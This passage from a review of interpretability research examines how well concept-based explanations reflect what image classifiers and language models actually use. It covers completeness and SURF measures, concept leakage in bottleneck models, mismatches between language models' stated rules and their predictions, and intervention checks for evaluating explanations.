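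The formula also compares overall accuracies, not individual predictions. If the model's predictions and the predictions made from the concepts are each right 90% of the time, completeness is 1, even though the two could disagree on up to 20% of cases.

### Testing the measures with random explanations

Yeh and colleagues suggest that if completeness is high but the concepts make no sense to people, the network may be using other concepts that are hard to explain. Alternatively, the completeness measure may be faulty. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) tested this possibility in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* by applying several measures to explanations of known quality.

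Kumar and Ahuja used the final layer of an image classifier as the perfect explanation, splitting each class's weights into a direction and its importance. They first randomized the importances, then the directions too. They compared a measure based on Yeh and colleagues' score, one from an earlier method called ICE, and their own, SURF. The table shows how often each measure's reconstruction from the explanation gave the same top class as the classifier.

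| Explanation | Based on completeness | ICE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importances | 9% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Random importances and directions | 98% | 3% | 1% |

The completeness-based measure rated random concepts far above the perfect explanation. Since the perfect explanation contains everything needed to compute the output, the 9% must come from the extra network that the measure trains. A second version, trained with a different objective, stayed at about 6% in all three settings. ICE's measure detected random directions but not random importances, because it does not use the importances.

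SURF multiplies each concept's value by its stated importance and adds the results to get a score for each class, without using an extra network. It then compares all the scores with the classifier's. With random importances, the top class was still right 97.5% of the time, but 86% of the probability was on the wrong classes, so checking only the top class is a poor test.

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods for finding concepts, with five concepts per class. On the object photographs, the best method, a sparse autoencoder, still misplaced an average of 19.5% of the probability. The multi-dimensional method of Vielhaben and colleagues misplaced 43%, although it gave the right top class for 99.4% of the images. Yeh and colleagues' method misplaced 88%.

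This is good evidence that the listed concepts and importances often do not add up to the model's output, but it is a strict standard for some of the methods. Most of them find concepts separately for each class, using only images of that class, while SURF also tests them on images of every other class. SURF covers only the final layer, and its perfect explanation is a list of weights that people may not be able to name, so an explanation can be faithful without containing any true concept.

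### Information hidden in concept scores

Even a bottleneck model may not use its concepts the way people interpret them, because the exact value of a concept's score can carry information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. This problem is called leakage.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage with their robot images. Some of their models learned from concept labels supplied by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. The researchers first replaced some of each model's concept predictions with the true values, which should help. They then repeated the test with the model's own predictions, rounded so that a concept counted as present if its predicted probability was above 0.5. Rounding removes the exact size of the score but corrects no errors.

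The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the robots whose concepts the researchers replaced. Each figure is an average over replacing up to one, up to three, or all of the concepts.

| Concepts | Model's own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Discovered, with correct labels | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Discovered, labeled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
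| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With automatic labels, the models became less accurate when either the true concept values or the models' own answers replaced the scores. The models were therefore relying on something in the scores besides whether each concept was present.

The test does not show why accuracy falls. For these models, the researchers replaced "present" with the 95th percentile of the training scores and "absent" with the 5th. This could lower accuracy by removing label information, by removing real uncertainty about the concepts, or by producing unusual combinations of extreme scores. In each case, someone who reads the concepts only as "present" or "absent" has an incomplete explanation.

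Skirzyński and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of 25 bird species. A model with CLIP's concept labels identified 84.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on human labels. After the researchers corrected every concept, the model with CLIP's labels fell to 44.5% and the model with human labels rose to 70.6%. These figures come from a single run, but the differences are large. On Derm7pt, a skin-lesion dataset, both models started at about 69%. With up to five concepts corrected, the model with human labels rose to 83.8% and the model with CLIP's labels fell to 60.2%.

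A low leakage score doesn't rule out that a model predicts well without the true concepts. One published measure of leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the concept's true value does. Of the four designs that Skirzyński and colleagues compared, ECBM had the lowest score, close to zero. But before any concept is corrected, ECBM predicts the label directly from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information about the label.

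### Language models that predict better than they explain

A language model can state its explanation in words, so researchers can check whether the stated rule accounts for its predictions. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) did this in *Beyond Prediction* with 48 artificial rules. Each example had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a label of HELP or HURT. Each rule combined conditions on at most four attributes, requiring that all, any or a minimum number of the conditions be met.

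The models saw 100 or 200 labeled examples, then either predicted the labels of new examples or stated the rule. Liu and colleagues checked whether any other allowed rule would fit the same examples. Only the true rule fitted in 47 of the 48 cases with 100 examples, and in all 48 with 200. Unlike the hexagon, this test therefore had almost no valid alternatives that could be wrongly marked as errors.

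| Task | Result across four models and three types of rule |
|---|---|
| Predicting new labels directly | 67% to 83% correct |
| Predicting with the rule the model stated | 50% to 63% correct |
| Stating a rule equivalent to the true one | 0% to 6% of cases |
| Applying the true rule when given it | 64% to 100% correct |

The models' stated rules were often no more accurate than guessing, which would be right half of the time. The rules gave the wrong answer for 32% to 39% of the examples that the same model had predicted correctly.

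The main fault was listing too many attributes. The models' stated rules included about seven on average, nearly all of those available, and never exactly the right set. In an "all of them" rule, an extra attribute does no harm if the rule allows all three of its values, which is how a few stated rules could still be equivalent to the true one. Extra attributes ruin an "any of them" rule, however. If the rule lists seven attributes with one allowed value each, a random example has a 94% chance of satisfying at least one condition, so the result is HELP almost every time.

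Trouble applying rules explains only part of the gap. When the models could reason briefly before applying the true rule, they were 81% to 100% accurate, but reasoning did not reliably help them find the rule. When told both the relevant attributes and the allowed values, they usually stated the rule correctly, but for two of the three types of rule that information is the whole answer.

Liu and colleagues trained a small model to state rules. It stated 96% of new rules correctly, but its direct predictions fell to chance, so it could describe a rule without using it to predict. Training on both tasks raised both scores to at least 97%, though this does not prove that the model's predictions depend on the rule it states.

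Liu and colleagues compared four models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's strongest models would do. The method is still useful for newer models because it tests the stated rule separately from the predictions.

### Checking the model before scoring the explanation

Before researchers score an explanation against planted concepts, they should confirm by intervention that the model uses those concepts. For artificial images, the procedure could be:

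1. Train the model and check that it predicts well on new data.
2. Redraw each test image with one planted concept changed and everything else the same. Check that the prediction changes when the rule says it should.
3. Change the distractors in the same way, and check that the prediction stays the same.
4. Change concepts in groups, to find evidence that is redundant.
5. Score explanations against the planted rule only if the model passes. Otherwise, use the measured effects as the reference.

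Accuracy alone cannot replace these steps. Skirzyński and colleagues prevented one robot model from using knees, although knees affect the true label. Its training accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.0% for the unrestricted model, so it would probably have passed an ordinary check. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy on test robots by only one or two points, while the unrestricted model gained about eight.

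Finding a concept in a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it to predict. The same researchers studied CEM, a bottleneck design that passes a list of numbers for each concept to the second stage. For robots with unfamiliar feet, a classifier could tell from these numbers, with 99% accuracy, whether the feet were pointy, but CEM made little use of this information in its predictions.

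The checks take more work than a standard recovery test. Changing five concepts in every combination requires 32 versions of each image, and 15 shapes require 32,768, so for larger problems researchers would have to test a sample of the combinations. They would also have to repeat the checks for every trained model, since training from another random start may lead to a different solution. The synthetic images are easy to make with a drawing program, but changing one finding in a real scan is difficult and can leave traces of the edit.

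The interventions can also mislead. If low oxygen and fast breathing always occur together in training, an example with only one of them is unlike any of the training examples, and the model's response to it may not show how the model handles ordinary cases. Kumar and Ahuja raise a similar objection to methods that delete concepts from activations. Setting a value to zero may not remove the concept completely, may affect other concepts, and may produce activations that never occur naturally.

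A model that passes the checks may still compute the label through intermediate steps that the planted concepts do not describe. The checks show how its output depends on the input, but they do not show that it represents each concept separately. Excluding every model that fails would also remove the models that use shortcuts, which people most need explanations to expose.

It is therefore better to keep some of the models that fail to use the planted concept as controls. Researchers could train two models on the same type of image, one that uses the concept and one that does not, as shown by interventions, and run the explanation method on both. If the method reports the concept for both models, its output reflects the data rather than what each model uses. This control works only for concepts that the researchers thought to change, so they could still miss a shortcut through an unplanned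 feature, such as the image background.
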